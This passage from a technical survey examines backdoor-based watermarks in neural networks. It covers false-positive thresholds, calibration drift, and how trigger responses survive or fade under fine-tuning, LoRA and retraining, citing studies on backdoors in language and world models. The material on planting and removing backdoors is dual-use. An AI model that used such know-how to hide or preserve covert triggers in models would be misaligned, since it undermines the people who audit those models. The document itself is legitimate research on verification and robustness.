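One is to fit a curve to the highest clean scores and extend it. *ShapeMark* (2026), which watermarks the output of image generators, does this with 10,000 clean images and a target of 1 in 1,000,000. It picks a high score $u$, which between 1% and 5% of the clean images exceed, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. This distribution has a scale $\beta$ and a shape $\xi$, which determines how quickly the tail dies away. Let $r$ be the share of clean images above $u$ divided by the target rate. The distance from $u$ to the threshold, measured in units of $\beta$,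 is then

$$\frac{\tau - u}{\beta} = \frac{r^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}$$

The result is very sensitive to $\xi$. If the owner fits the curve to the top 1% of scores (100 images), $r$ is 10,000. When $\xi$ is zero, the right-hand side becomes $\ln r$ and the threshold lies $9.2\beta$ above $u$. With 100 images, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, and the distance ranges from $6.0\beta$ at $\xi = -0.1$ to $15.1\beta$ at $\xi = 0.1$. The fit also can't account for a rare kind of image that scores unusually high but is missing from the calibration set. *ShapeMark* acknowledges that its threshold depends on the fit, and recommends more clean images or further checks before anyone relies on it in practice.

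The other option is to design the watermark so that the owner can calculate the rate from a random key. In *VideoMarkBench* (2025), a decoder reads a string of bits from each image and compares it with a secret string drawn at random. An unmarked image matches each bit with a probability of one half, so the binomial distribution gives the threshold. For an FPR below 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 27 matches out of 32 bits (84%) or 67 out of 96 (70%), so a longer string can have a larger share of wrong bits and still be detected.

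Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, does the same for cosine scores. The key is a random direction in a space of $d = 2{,}048$ dimensions, and the test flags an image if its vector lies close enough to that direction or its opposite. For a threshold $c$ on the absolute value of the cosine, the rate is

$$\text{FPR} = 1 - I_{c^2}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{d-1}{2}\right)$$

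where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function. A cosine of just 0.086 is enough for 1 in 10,000, and 0.108 for 1 in 1,000,000, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

The formula gives an average over keys, but an owner uses one key on many images. A single key has the calculated rate only if the image vectors are spread evenly in all directions, and in practice they aren't. Fernandez therefore applies whitening, which centres the vectors and removes the correlations between their components. At a calculated rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the test then flagged none of 100,000 ordinary photographs and one of the 1,281,167 images in ImageNet. That is about what the formula predicts, although the ImageNet result only shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1 in 270,000. An owner whose stored vector is the average of trigger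 vectors can't use the formula and has to count false alarms instead.

An approximation in the test can also make a calculated false-positive rate wrong. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran text watermark detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with 10 keys each, giving a million results. Earlier checks had used around 500 unmarked texts. Thresholds from the normal distribution gave far more false positives than the stated rate, because the approximation was poor in the tail and repeated phrases were counted as independent evidence. One ordinary passage had a p-value of $10^{-21}$ because of its repeated formatting. Using exact formulas and scoring each repeated phrase only once brought the measured rates into line with the stated ones in nearly all settings. *TextSeal* (2026) follows the same practice with a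 million unmarked passages and finds that its measured rate stays close to the stated one down to about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a million passages should produce about 100 false positives, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%.

A watermark's average FPR across keys can meet its target even when many individual keys exceed it. Dao and colleagues tested nine text and image watermarks with 1,000 keys each, at a stated FPR of 1%. No method's average exceeded 1.00% on any dataset, but on each method's worst dataset, between 4.3% and 17.1% of keys had an FPR above 1.5%. For *TextSeal*, one of the nine, the figure was 14.2%.

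They suggest a stricter threshold to fix this. If the average FPR over keys is at most $\alpha^2/4$, then at most a share $\alpha/2$ of keys can have an FPR above $\alpha/2$, since a larger share would push the average over $\alpha^2/4$. The total chance of drawing one of those keys or getting a false alarm from another key is then at most $\alpha$. In their tests, the stricter threshold brought every key's FPR below 1.5%. It lowered the TPR of the three image watermarks by at most 0.1 percentage points, but lowered that of one text watermark from 99.4% to 89.4%.

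A target FPR of 1 in 10,000 requires a larger adjustment, because the owner must run the test at 2.5 in a billion. A 32-bit message would then have to match on all 32 bits instead of 27. In the cosine test with 2,048 dimensions, the threshold rises only from 0.086 to 0.131. An owner with a short message would do better to measure the FPR of the key they intend to use.

| Method | Clean images needed | What the owner has to assume |
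|---|---|---|
| Counting | About 30,000 for 1 in 10,000, or 3 million for 1 in 1,000,000 | Later clean images will be like the calibration set |
| Fitting the tail | *ShapeMark* uses 10,000 for 1 in 1,000,000 | As for counting, and scores beyond the highest one seen follow the fitted curve |
| Drawing random keys | None for the calculation, but as many as for counting to check one key | The key is random and independent of the images, and the formula matches the test |

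### When the clean scores move

Counting and tail fitting both assume that future clean images will score like those in the calibration set. Fine-tuning can break this assumption because it changes the encoder's vectors for all images while the stored watermark vector stays the same. Quantisation rounds the calculations that produce those vectors, and JPEG compression and cropping change the clean images. If clean images' scores rise, a fixed threshold will give more false positives than the owner intended.

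When the threshold is set for a very low false-positive rate (FPR), a small change in the distribution of clean scores can multiply that rate. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold for an FPR of 1 in 10,000 lies 3.72 standard deviations above their average. If all clean scores then rise by half a standard deviation, the FPR becomes 6.4 in 10,000. If they rise by a full standard deviation, it becomes 33 in 10,000. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by a fifth, the FPR becomes nearly 10 in 10,000.

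Dao and colleagues measured this kind of drift when the type of content changed. They calibrated each key on 10,000 texts or images for an FPR of 1%. On new examples from the same source, almost every key stayed below 1.5%. They also tested the detector for SynthID, Google's text watermark, on Python code after calibrating it on web text. All 1,000 keys failed, flagging more than a third of the unmarked code on average.

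The same weakness appeared with images. When the threshold for one watermark was calibrated on everyday photographs and tested on other kinds of image, such as chest X-rays, up to 40.1% of keys had a false-positive rate above 1.5%. With the watermark's original theoretical threshold, that share was at most 4.8%, so calibrating on the wrong kind of image was worse than not calibrating.

Drift over time also made calibration less reliable. For several text watermarks and one image watermark calibrated on one year's data, the share of failing keys grew as the test data came from later years of the same source. These experiments changed the content, not the detector. Fine-tuning and quantisation change the model that produces the scores, so an owner has even less reason to assume that an old threshold still holds.

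### Freezing or recalibrating

An owner who tests a processed copy can keep the original threshold to measure how the existing check would perform on a copy whose history the owner doesn't know. The owner can also set a new threshold from clean images that have been through the same processing, to test whether trigger images still stand out from clean images at the intended false-positive rate.

The two can produce quite different results. The figures below continue the earlier example, with normally distributed scores and an original TPR of 82% at an FPR of 1 in 10,000. Shifts are in standard deviations.

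| Effect of processing | FPR at the frozen threshold | TPR at the frozen threshold | TPR after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 82% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 6.4 in 10,000 | 92% | 82% |
| All scores fall by 1 | About 1 in 800,000 | 47% | 82% |
| Only clean scores rise by 0.5 | 6.4 in 10,000 | 82% | 66% |

The frozen threshold makes the watermark look stronger when all scores rise, even though the trigger images stand out no better than before. If all scores fall, the watermark looks badly damaged, but recalibrating the threshold recovers all of the lost detections. The last row is the most misleading because the frozen TPR is unchanged even though the watermark has become harder to detect.

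A study that uses a fixed threshold should therefore measure the FPR again on processed clean images. Without that check, a TPR reported at an FPR of 1 in 10,000 is unsupported for the processed copy. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* runs its decoders on unmarked images after JPEG compression at quality 75, reduction to half size, and a 70% crop. Where it can calculate a false-match rate, it requires a rate of at most 1 in 1,000,000 and also checks that no unmarked image reaches the threshold. Otherwise, it reports only that it observed no false detections, and notes that its collection is far too small to prove a rate of even 1 in 1,000.

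Recalibration has to follow the same rules as the original calibration. It needs about 30,000 independent clean images for each kind of processing, and separate images for checking the result. The same 30,000 photographs can be used for the original model, the fine-tuned copy and the quantised copy, which also makes the three easier to compare. For a suspected copy behind a paid service, the owner would need to send all of these images as queries, and may not know how the service processes them.

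## Testing the watermark after clean fine-tuning

Companies that license an image classifier often fine-tune it on their own photographs. None of those photographs contains a trigger, so the new training doesn't reinforce the model's secret responses to triggers. To test whether the watermark survives, the owner fine-tunes a copy of the marked model as a customer might, then runs the usual watermark check against a threshold set in advance.

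Some researchers use "fine-tuning" to mean adjusting a few thousand weights in one layer, while others use it to mean changing all of a network's millions of weights over 50 rounds of training. This difference causes much of the disagreement about whether backdoor watermarks survive fine-tuning.

### What the tester has to choose

An image classifier's earlier layers turn the picture into a vector of features, and its last layer turns that vector into a score for each class. If the tester freezes the weights of the earlier layers and trains only the last one, each trigger image still produces the same vector, and only its scores can change. If the tester trains all the layers, the vector can change too.

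The tester also has to decide whether to keep the last layer. A customer who wants to classify dog breeds instead of vehicles needs a new last layer, and its weights start as random numbers.

The choice of fine-tuning data affects how much the model changes. Images like those it already classifies well produce small errors and therefore small corrections to its weights, while a new task produces large ones.

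The size of each correction also depends on the learning rate. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, each step changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $L$ is the error on the current batch of clean images and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In a model that already fits its data, the gradient $\nabla L$ is small, so SGD hardly moves it. Adam, a common alternative, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. A weight can then move by roughly $\eta$ at every step even when the gradients are tiny. A learning rate of 0.001 can therefore be gentle under SGD and harsh under Adam.

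The number of steps matters as well. Over $T$ steps of Adam with learning rate $\eta$, a weight can move by at most about $\eta T$, though it usually moves much less because many of the steps cancel out. Readers therefore need the optimiser and the number of steps, as well as the learning rate, to judge how hard the test was.

### The four protocols of 2018

Adi and colleagues defined four protocols that later papers still use. They combine two choices, which layers to train and whether to restart the last layer from random weights:

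| | Train the last layer only | Train all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last layer's weights | Fine-tune last layer (FTLL) | Fine-tune all layers (FTAL) |
| Restart the last layer from random weights | Retrain last layer (RTLL) | Retrain all layers (RTAL) |

The name "retrain all layers" is a little misleading, because only the last layer is retrained from scratch, while the others continue from their trained weights.

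They applied the protocols to ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, with as many images and epochs (passes over the data) as in the original training. For watermarks planted from the start of training, trigger accuracy stayed roughly the same under all four protocols on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Watermarks added to a finished model did no better than these under any protocol, and retraining all layers on CIFAR-100 sharply reduced their trigger accuracy. When they added a second trigger set to an already marked model, retraining had the same effect on the new set, but the original survived. Results for one way of planting a watermark therefore don't carry over to another.

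For years these results were the main evidence that backdoor watermarks survive fine-tuning, but the test was fairly mild. The original training used SGD with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 20 epochs. Fine-tuning used the last of these rates, about 0.001 on CIFAR, when the model had already converged. On ImageNet, further training on the same dataset left trigger accuracy at 100%, but ordinary accuracy moved only from 66.51% to 66.62%, which suggests the model had changed very little.

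*DeepTracer* repeated the four protocols with its own watermark, whose triggers combine pictures from four classes. Training only the last layer damaged the watermark least, and resetting the last layer did more damage than keeping its weights. The lowest trigger accuracy was 56.70%, after retraining all layers on CIFAR-100.

Whether matching 56.70% of the triggers counts as survival depends on the rule for claiming ownership. *DeepTracer* requires a match rate above 20%, so its watermark passed. Adi and colleagues proposed that an owner could still claim a model if it remained accurate on both the ordinary test images and the trigger set. A model that misses over 40% of its triggers would fail that standard, even if it matched far more than chance would explain.

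### When the new task has different classes

If a customer replaces the last layer, the labels the owner expects may no longer exist. A model that now classifies dog breeds can't output "airplane", even if its earlier layers still respond strongly to the trigger.

Adi and colleagues solved this by saving the original last layer. After retraining all layers on a new task, they replaced the new last layer with the saved one and ran the triggers through the model. The last column below shows the number of matches that the binomial test requires for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 with 100 random labels.

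| Original task and new task | Accuracy on the new task | Trigger accuracy | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 81.87% | 72% | 24 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 to STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% | 7 of 100 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 90.53% | 24% | 4 of 100 |

The ImageNet watermark lost three quarters of its triggers and is still easy to detect, thanks to the 1,000 classes.

This method has two drawbacks. First, the owner needs the suspected model's file or a service that returns its feature vectors, and most services return only an answer. Second, the old layer comes from the marked model, so its weights already depend on the secret labels, whereas the binomial test assumes that nothing in the suspected model does. Given an unrelated network's vectors, the old layer should produce the secret labels only by chance. But if the owner and a competitor started from the same public model, the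 competitor's vectors might be similar enough to the owner's to produce more matches than that. The owner should therefore attach the old layer to several unmarked models, including any public model they started from, and count how many triggers match.

An owner who can only query the model can still use any triggers whose labels remain. If a customer keeps six of ten classes, about 24 of 40 randomly labelled triggers will still have a valid label, and an unmarked model matches each of them with a probability of at most 1 in 6. The owner then needs 13 matches out of 24, rather than 13 out of 40. They must choose the 24 by label alone, before seeing any of the model's answers. If none of the original classes remain, the owner cannot tell from a failed check whether the watermark is still in the model.

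*DeepTracer* avoided the problem by choosing pairs of tasks with equal numbers of classes. Its trigger accuracy stayed above 70% in every transfer. However, the models transferred from CIFAR-100 to a 100-class subset of ImageNet averaged only 8.72% accuracy on the new task. These models are too inaccurate to use, so their average trigger accuracy of 74.48% is weak evidence of how well the watermark survives successful fine-tuning.

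### Five schemes under the same test

Ngo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, fine-tuning five kinds of backdoor watermark in the same way. The simplest, which they call Adi, mixes triggers into ordinary training. ROWBACK changes which layers it trains at each iteration, to spread the watermark through the network. Certified averages its corrections over many noisy copies of the weights, which guarantees that the watermark survives any sufficiently small change to the model's weights. EWE (entangled watermark embedding) makes the network represent triggers and ordinary images similarly. APP (adversarial parametric perturbation) trains the watermark to also work in models with similar weights.

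They combined these schemes with four kinds of trigger for CIFAR-10 classifiers: photographs with added text, photographs with added noise, photographs with a small adversarial alteration, and unrelated pictures of house numbers. Each trigger set had 200 images, which were all labelled "airplane" in one version and given varied labels in the other. They used two networks, ResNet-18 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer that processes an image as a series of patches. ROWBACK and EWE ran only on ResNet-18 because their original code customised the layers of that family of networks.

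After setting aside images for triggers, they used 70% of the training images to train and watermark the models and kept the other 30%, about 15,000, for fine-tuning. The models had therefore not seen the fine-tuning images, but these were of the same kind as the original training images and had the same classes. They fine-tuned all layers with Adam for 50 epochs in batches of 256, or about 2,900 steps, at learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001.

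Nearly all the watermarks were close to perfect at the start. The ranges below cover the schemes that they tested in each case.

| Trigger | ResNet-18, one label | ResNet-18, several labels | ViT-S, one label | ViT-S, several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100% | 100% | 99.5–100% | 89.5–100% |
| Noise | 100% | 98.5–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| House numbers | 100% | 99.5–100% | 100% | 92–100% |
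| Adversarial alteration | 100% | 74.5–100% | 100% | 95.5–100% |

The 74.5% belongs to ROWBACK, so part of its shortfall was there before any fine-tuning.

Trigger accuracy fell in all five schemes, and no scheme was best across all triggers, labels and learning rates. ROWBACK lost more than the others in most cases. APP retained its accuracy well on ViT-S at the lowest learning rate. Certified's guarantee covers only weight changes up to a certain size. The drop in its trigger accuracy is consistent with that guarantee and shows that ordinary fine-tuning can exceed the limit.

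In the curves that Ngo and colleagues published, the accuracy of noise triggers on ResNet-18 swung up and down between epochs even at the lowest learning rate. The swings on ViT-S were milder. A tester who checks only the final epoch could therefore find a strong or weak watermark depending on when training stopped. Checking at several points during fine-tuning avoids this.

In most cases, watermarks with one label survived better than those with several. The difference was clear on ViT-S and less clear on ResNet-18. Ngo and colleagues suggest that using several labels takes up more of the network's capacity and leaves fewer examples for learning each one. With 10 classes and 200 triggers, each label would have about 20 examples instead of 200. They recommend using a single label for durability.

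Giving every trigger the same label can also raise the detection threshold, however, so higher trigger accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better detection. With 200 independently drawn labels and 10 classes, the owner needs only 38 matches, or 19%, for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. For single-label noise triggers, Lukas and colleagues measured a threshold of 48.7%, even at a 5% false-positive rate. A single-label noise watermark with 45% trigger accuracy would therefore go undetected, even though 25% would be enough for one with random labels. A comparison of the two should use the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which Ngo and colleagues did not measure.

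They also tested whether mixing some of the original training images into the fine-tuning data helps preserve the watermark, as a customer working with the owner might do. They added one batch of original images after every two new batches, at a learning rate of 0.0005. On ResNet-18, watermarks with noise and house-number triggers faded more slowly, and EWE benefited most. On ViT-S, mixing in original images did not help, and in some cases the watermark faded faster.

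### How the protocol decides the verdict

Adi and colleagues had reported that the simplest of the five schemes survived fine-tuning in a network of the same type and on the same dataset. Some details of the watermark differed, such as the kind of trigger, but the largest difference was probably the fine-tuning. Adi and colleagues continued with SGD at the final learning rate from training. The later experiment fine-tuned with Adam at 10 to 100 times the final training rate of 0.00001. The highest rate, 0.001, was also the rate at which the original training had begun.

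In *ROSE*, Kallas and Furon fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the lowest rate in the comparison by Ngo and colleagues. Over 2,900 steps of Adam, a weight could move by at most about 0.03 at that rate, compared with 0.3 at 0.0001 and 3 at 0.001. Fine-tuning at 0.00001 is a reasonable test of whether a watermark survives a customer's small adjustments, but not of whether it would survive at 0.001.

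Some watermarking papers report both survival and loss after fine-tuning. *Watermarking Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Emerging Networked Applications via Activation Perturbation* (2025) compares several watermarks in a type of network that learns the shape of its activation functions. After eight epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, all but one of the existing schemes still had a trigger accuracy of 100%. Their watermarks were easier to lose at 0.01. Testing only at 0.001 would have made nearly every scheme look robust.

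The choice of layers to fine-tune can have as large an effect. In *X-Mark*, Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026) mark collections of chest X-rays so that the owner can recognise models trained on them. They fine-tuned only the fully connected layers of a marked ResNet-18 and froze the convolutional ones. In a standard ResNet-18, only one layer is fully connected, and it has a few thousand of the network's roughly 11 million weights. They trained on 10% of the clean images for up to 100 epochs, twice as many as Ngo and colleagues used, and both the model's ordinary accuracy and its response to the triggers stayed about the same. With the convolutional layers frozen, the triggers still produced almost exactly the same feature vectors, and the model had already learned from the same kind of data. Another 100 epochs would therefore add little to the test, but training the convolutional layers might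 change the result.

Customers with a new task often have to train more than a few layers. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Training all the layers gave 71.67% accuracy, while training only the last layer and the watermarked layers gave 49.77%. That paper's watermark is in the weights and needs no triggers, but the accuracy figures apply to any customer. Someone who wants the extra 22 percentage points will train the whole network, so a test that freezes most of it leaves out the most likely case.

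*X-Mark* also shows why the tester needs an unmarked model for comparison. When Kulkarni and colleagues sent triggers to a model that had never seen the marked data, the probability it gave to the target label rose by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.84 for a marked model. They suspect that the pattern resembles features that any X-ray classifier learns. Part of the response that persists after fine-tuning may therefore not come from the watermark.

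An unmarked model also shows whether the fine-tuning was realistic. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies backdoors in world models, networks that predict how an environment will react to an action. Its experiment isn't about watermarks, but the design suits them well. It fine-tunes a backdoored model and a clean one in the same way, trains a new controller on each, and records the controller's score with and without the trigger. With the full set of clean data, the scores were:

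| Learning rate | Backdoored model, without and with trigger | Clean model, without and with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 and 17 | 957 and 955 |
| 0.001 | 811 and 65 | 863 and 846 |
| 0.003 | 648 and 670 | 156 and 121 |

Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.003 seems to remove the backdoor, since the trigger no longer lowers the score, but it also cut the clean model's score from about 950 to 156. With less data, both the clean and the backdoored model scored around 50. A customer wouldn't choose a learning rate that does this much damage to a clean model, so the loss of the backdoor at that rate has little practical meaning.

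The gap between 648 and 156 in the last row is also a reason to be cautious about single runs. It is not obvious why a backdoor would make a model four times better at withstanding the same treatment, so much of the difference may be chance.

### Adapters

Many customers now fine-tune large models without changing the original weights. The most common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

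$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is $d \times d$, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, so the customer trains $2dr$ numbers instead of $d^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $r = 8$, that is 16,000 instead of a million.

Keeping $W$ unchanged doesn't necessarily make its watermark safer, because a small adapter can still change how the model responds to a trigger. An owner who has the model's file could remove a separate adapter and recover the marked weights exactly, but the public service answers using $W'$.

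The evidence is mixed on whether full fine-tuning or LoRA does more damage. In language models, *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning suppresses backdoors more than LoRA does. *SLIM* (2026) reports that LoRA weakened a watermark more than full fine-tuning did, though the watermark remained detectable after both. Results from one method may not hold for the other, so owners should test whichever their customers use.

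A watermark may be less durable if the owner plants it with LoRA. *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (2026) embeds coded messages in an image generator, rather than a trigger with a label. It compares a version watermarked by training all the weights with one watermarked mainly through LoRA, after fine-tuning all the weights of both for 1,000 steps on clean data. For one of its codes, the fully trained version scored 100% on both measures of message recovery after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, while the LoRA version scored 55% and 77.6%. At 0.0001, the fully trained version scored 77% and 88.4%, and the LoRA version scored 6% and 50.6%.

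The product that needs protection can be a LoRA adapter. *LoRAGuard* (2025) plants a watermark inside one and reports that it remained detectable after fine-tuning with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, the fine-tuning used only about 10 examples over up to 100 epochs. That may be typical of someone personalising an image generator, but it provides little evidence about whether the watermark would survive fine-tuning by a customer with thousands of pictures.

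### Large pretrained image encoders

The owner of an encoder reads the watermark from the feature vectors, so the watermark does not depend on classes that fine-tuning could remove. But customers buy the encoder to adapt it to other tasks, so they change it a great deal.

In *RandMark*, Chistyakova and Pautov fine-tuned all layers of the CLIP and DINOv2 encoders for 10 epochs with AdamW. With DINOv2, 870 of the 1,000 trigger images still produced the hidden message after fine-tuning to classify product photographs, and 750 did after fine-tuning for segmentation, which labels each pixel. Both results are above their cut-off of 600, so the owner would detect both copies. They had calculated that a copy should score below 750 only about once in a million cases. The segmentation copy, one of the few they tested, scored exactly 750, which suggests that real copies vary more than the calculation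 allows.

Their results for CLIP show why a test shouldn't stop early. The segmentation score rose from 0.32 after one epoch to 0.55 after five, so a one-epoch test would have examined a model that a customer would still be training. The watermark's extraction accuracy was still 0.97 after five epochs, but a smoothing-based watermark from the same family as Certified had fallen to zero by the third.

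*ActiveMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025), an earlier scheme by the same researchers, looks more durable, but it requires access to the inside of the model because checking for the watermark involves inserting the message into an intermediate layer. After DINOv2 was fine-tuned for segmentation, the message was found in 99% of images. For classification, the detection rate was 100% with a constant learning rate, 99.8% with a cosine schedule and 84.2% with a linear decay. The linear run used photographs of pets while the other two used photographs of products, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the schedule from that of the data.

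The watermark's position also had a large effect. When Chistyakova and Pautov inserted the message at block 12 of CLIP, 98.3% of images passed after fine-tuning for segmentation, compared with only 61% at block 14. At blocks 1, 2, 10 and 11, the scheme did not work even before fine-tuning.

*ArmSSL* (2026) reports p-values instead of detection rates. Its watermark had a p-value of $3 \times 10^{-26}$ in an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, and between $2 \times 10^{-15}$ and $9 \times 10^{-13}$ after fine-tuning on three datasets. An older scheme's p-value rose from a similar level to 1.00 on all three, so a strong signal before fine-tuning does not guarantee a strong one afterwards. In *ArmSSL*'s test of deliberate removal, the highest learning rate destroyed both the watermark and the encoder's usefulness, as in the world-model experiment.

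Watermarks created by marking training data vary just as widely in how well they survive fine-tuning. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) tests several in encoders that learn by comparing images, then fine-tunes those encoders for new tasks. One scheme, BLTO, kept a strong signal, while another, CTRL, lost most of its effect. A third, which uses a visible patch, held up only when the owner could see the full set of class probabilities. The same fine-tuned model could fail the check if the service returned only a label.

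*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports more encouraging results for robot models. The detection rate stayed close to 100% while a marked model learned a new suite of simulated tasks. It also stayed high when further training cut the robot's camera views from two to one. The new tasks came from the same family of simulations as the old ones, so these results don't show how well detection would work on a physical robot with different cameras.

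### A minimum test

A useful test should fine-tune all layers, because many customers do this and because freezing most of the network can hide a weakness in the watermark. Fine-tuning only the last layer takes little extra compute and can be added as a second test, but it can't replace the first. If customers are likely to change the classes, the test should include fine-tuning on a new task as well as on new images for the old one.

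The learning rates should range from the final rate of the original training to at least its initial rate, in steps of no more than tenfold. For the models of Ngo and colleagues, that would mean 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, each with Adam. The tester should continue training until accuracy on the customer's task stops improving, and should check the triggers at several points during training.

The tester should also put an unmarked model, with the same architecture and training data, through each of these treatments and record both models' task accuracy and trigger accuracy before and after. If the fine-tuning data contain many airplanes, for example, an unmarked model may start labelling noisy pictures "airplane" as well, and only this comparison will show it.

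| Marked copy after fine-tuning | Unmarked copy after the same fine-tuning | What the owner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the check, good task accuracy | Fails the check | The watermark is detectable after this treatment |
| Fails the check, good task accuracy | Fails the check, good task accuracy | This check no longer detects the watermark |
| Fails the check, poor task accuracy | Poor task accuracy | The treatment is too harsh to represent a real customer |
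| Passes the check | Also passes the check | The check can't tell a copy from an innocent model |

The tester should repeat the experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the images. The repeats should include planting the watermark again with new triggers, because fine-tuning one marked model many times can't show whether its triggers were unusually likely to survive. Five seeds at three learning rates, with an unmarked model fine-tuned alongside each marked one, require 30 fine-tuning runs, which is manageable for a ResNet-18 but would take a lot of compute for a large encoder. Even if all five marked copies pass at a given learning rate, the true share of copies that would fail at that rate could be as high as 45%, with 95% confidence.

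## Telling a weakened watermark from an erased one

A marked model that fails its owner's check after fine-tuning may still have traces of the watermark in its weights. Counting matches can't reveal these traces, because a model whose watermark response has been suppressed and a model that never had that response can both score 4 out of 40.

### Why clean training weakens the response

Training on clean images adjusts the weights to lower the error on those images. The same weights help produce the secret answers, so those answers change too, and without triggers in the data, training doesn't correct them. Ngo and colleagues see this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task loses its skill at the first.

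Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, built a tiny network in which anyone can check this by hand. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and should answer 1 if their sum is above 1. The trigger is $x_2 = -1$, which never occurs in ordinary data, and the secret answer is 1. If $R(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0, the marked network answers 1 whenever this score is positive:

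$$s = R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1$$

The watermarked network's score is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ for ordinary inputs, as the task requires, and $x_1$ for the trigger, which gives the secret answer. A second network, trained on the first one's answers to ordinary inputs, learned the score $0.96x_1 + 1.08x_2 - 1$. The two networks give the same answer for nearly all ordinary inputs, but the second one's score for the trigger is never above −0.04, so it answers 0. Training on clean data alone does not favour a network with the watermark over one without it.

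How far fine-tuning moves the weights depends heavily on the learning rate. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Adam and measured the distance as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. After one epoch, the weights had moved 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 19.93 at 0.001. After ten epochs, the distances were 8.45 and 45.73.

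A watermark can stop working after a fairly small change to the model's weights. *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, by Gan, Li and colleagues, measured how far the weights moved as a share of their overall size. Just 40 steps of SGD at a learning rate of 0.05 moved a watermarked model's weights by 14%, which left trigger accuracy low and ordinary accuracy high. In the direction that hurt the triggers most, a move of 3% brought trigger accuracy close to zero. Clean fine-tuning isn't directed that way, so it usually has to move the weights further to have the same effect.

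The drift does more damage when triggers and ordinary images share features. A photograph with text on it is mostly an ordinary photograph, so fine-tuning will change how the network processes it. An unrelated picture relies on features that the new data may barely affect. In *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023) compared triggers placed on CIFAR-10 photographs with triggers placed on patches of one unrelated street scene. They then reinitialised the last layer and retrained the whole network on clean images. Trigger accuracy for two patterns fell to 4.13% and 3.42% on the photographs, and to 19.94% and 12.81% on the street patches. An unmarked model given the same retraining scored 7.41% and 6.10% on the patches, so the advantage was real but modest.

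### A landscape with two weights

Imagine a network with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and draw its error as the height of a landscape above them. Suppose that the error on the original clean images is

$$L(a,b) = \frac{a^2(4-a)^2}{16}$$

This landscape has two valleys, at $a = 0$ and $a = 4$, with a ridge between them at $a = 2$. A basin is a valley together with the slopes leading down into it. The weight $b$ doesn't affect how the model handles clean images, so the valley floors are flat in the $b$ direction. Suppose also that the marked model is at $a = b = 0$ and the triggers work only if both weights stay within 0.25 of zero.

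| Where fine-tuning leaves the weights | Where retraining on the original images takes them | The triggers |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ | $a = 0$, $b = 0$ | Work again |
| $a = 3$, $b = 0$ | $a = 4$, $b = 0$ | Still fail |
| $a = 0$, $b = 0.5$ | $a = 0$, $b = 0.5$ | Still fail |

All three models fail the owner's check after fine-tuning. In the top row, fine-tuning has stopped the triggers working but left the weights in the same basin, so the slope of the clean error leads back to the watermark. In the middle row, large steps have moved the weights over the ridge. The model will do its ordinary job just as well at $a = 4$, but the triggers don't work there. In the bottom row, the new images have changed a weight that the original images don't constrain, so nothing moves it back.

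### Bringing the response back

Ngo and colleagues tested whether this kind of recovery happens in real networks. They took the copies from their fine-tuning comparison of five schemes and trained them for another 30 epochs on the original clean images, without any triggers.

| Trigger | Copies fine-tuned at 0.0001 | Copies fine-tuned at 0.0005 or 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Trigger accuracy rose for every scheme | It rose on ResNet-18, but swung between high and low values |
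| Noise | It rose for every scheme, in some cases to 100% | No clear trend, especially on ViT-S |
| Adversarial alteration | It rose for every scheme | It sometimes rose after fine-tuning at 0.0005 |
| Text | Little recovery, and some copies got worse | Little recovery, and some copies got worse |

On ViT-S, the APP scheme with house-number triggers recovered clearly at all three learning rates. Ngo and colleagues attribute the difference between house numbers and text to how much each resembles ordinary photographs.

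They also plotted the path of the ResNet-18 weights on a two-dimensional projection of the loss landscape. In nearly every case the path turned sharply when retraining began, usually towards lower error on the triggers. This is consistent with a basin, but the projection is accurate only near the end of the path, so the plots are weaker evidence than the recovered accuracy.

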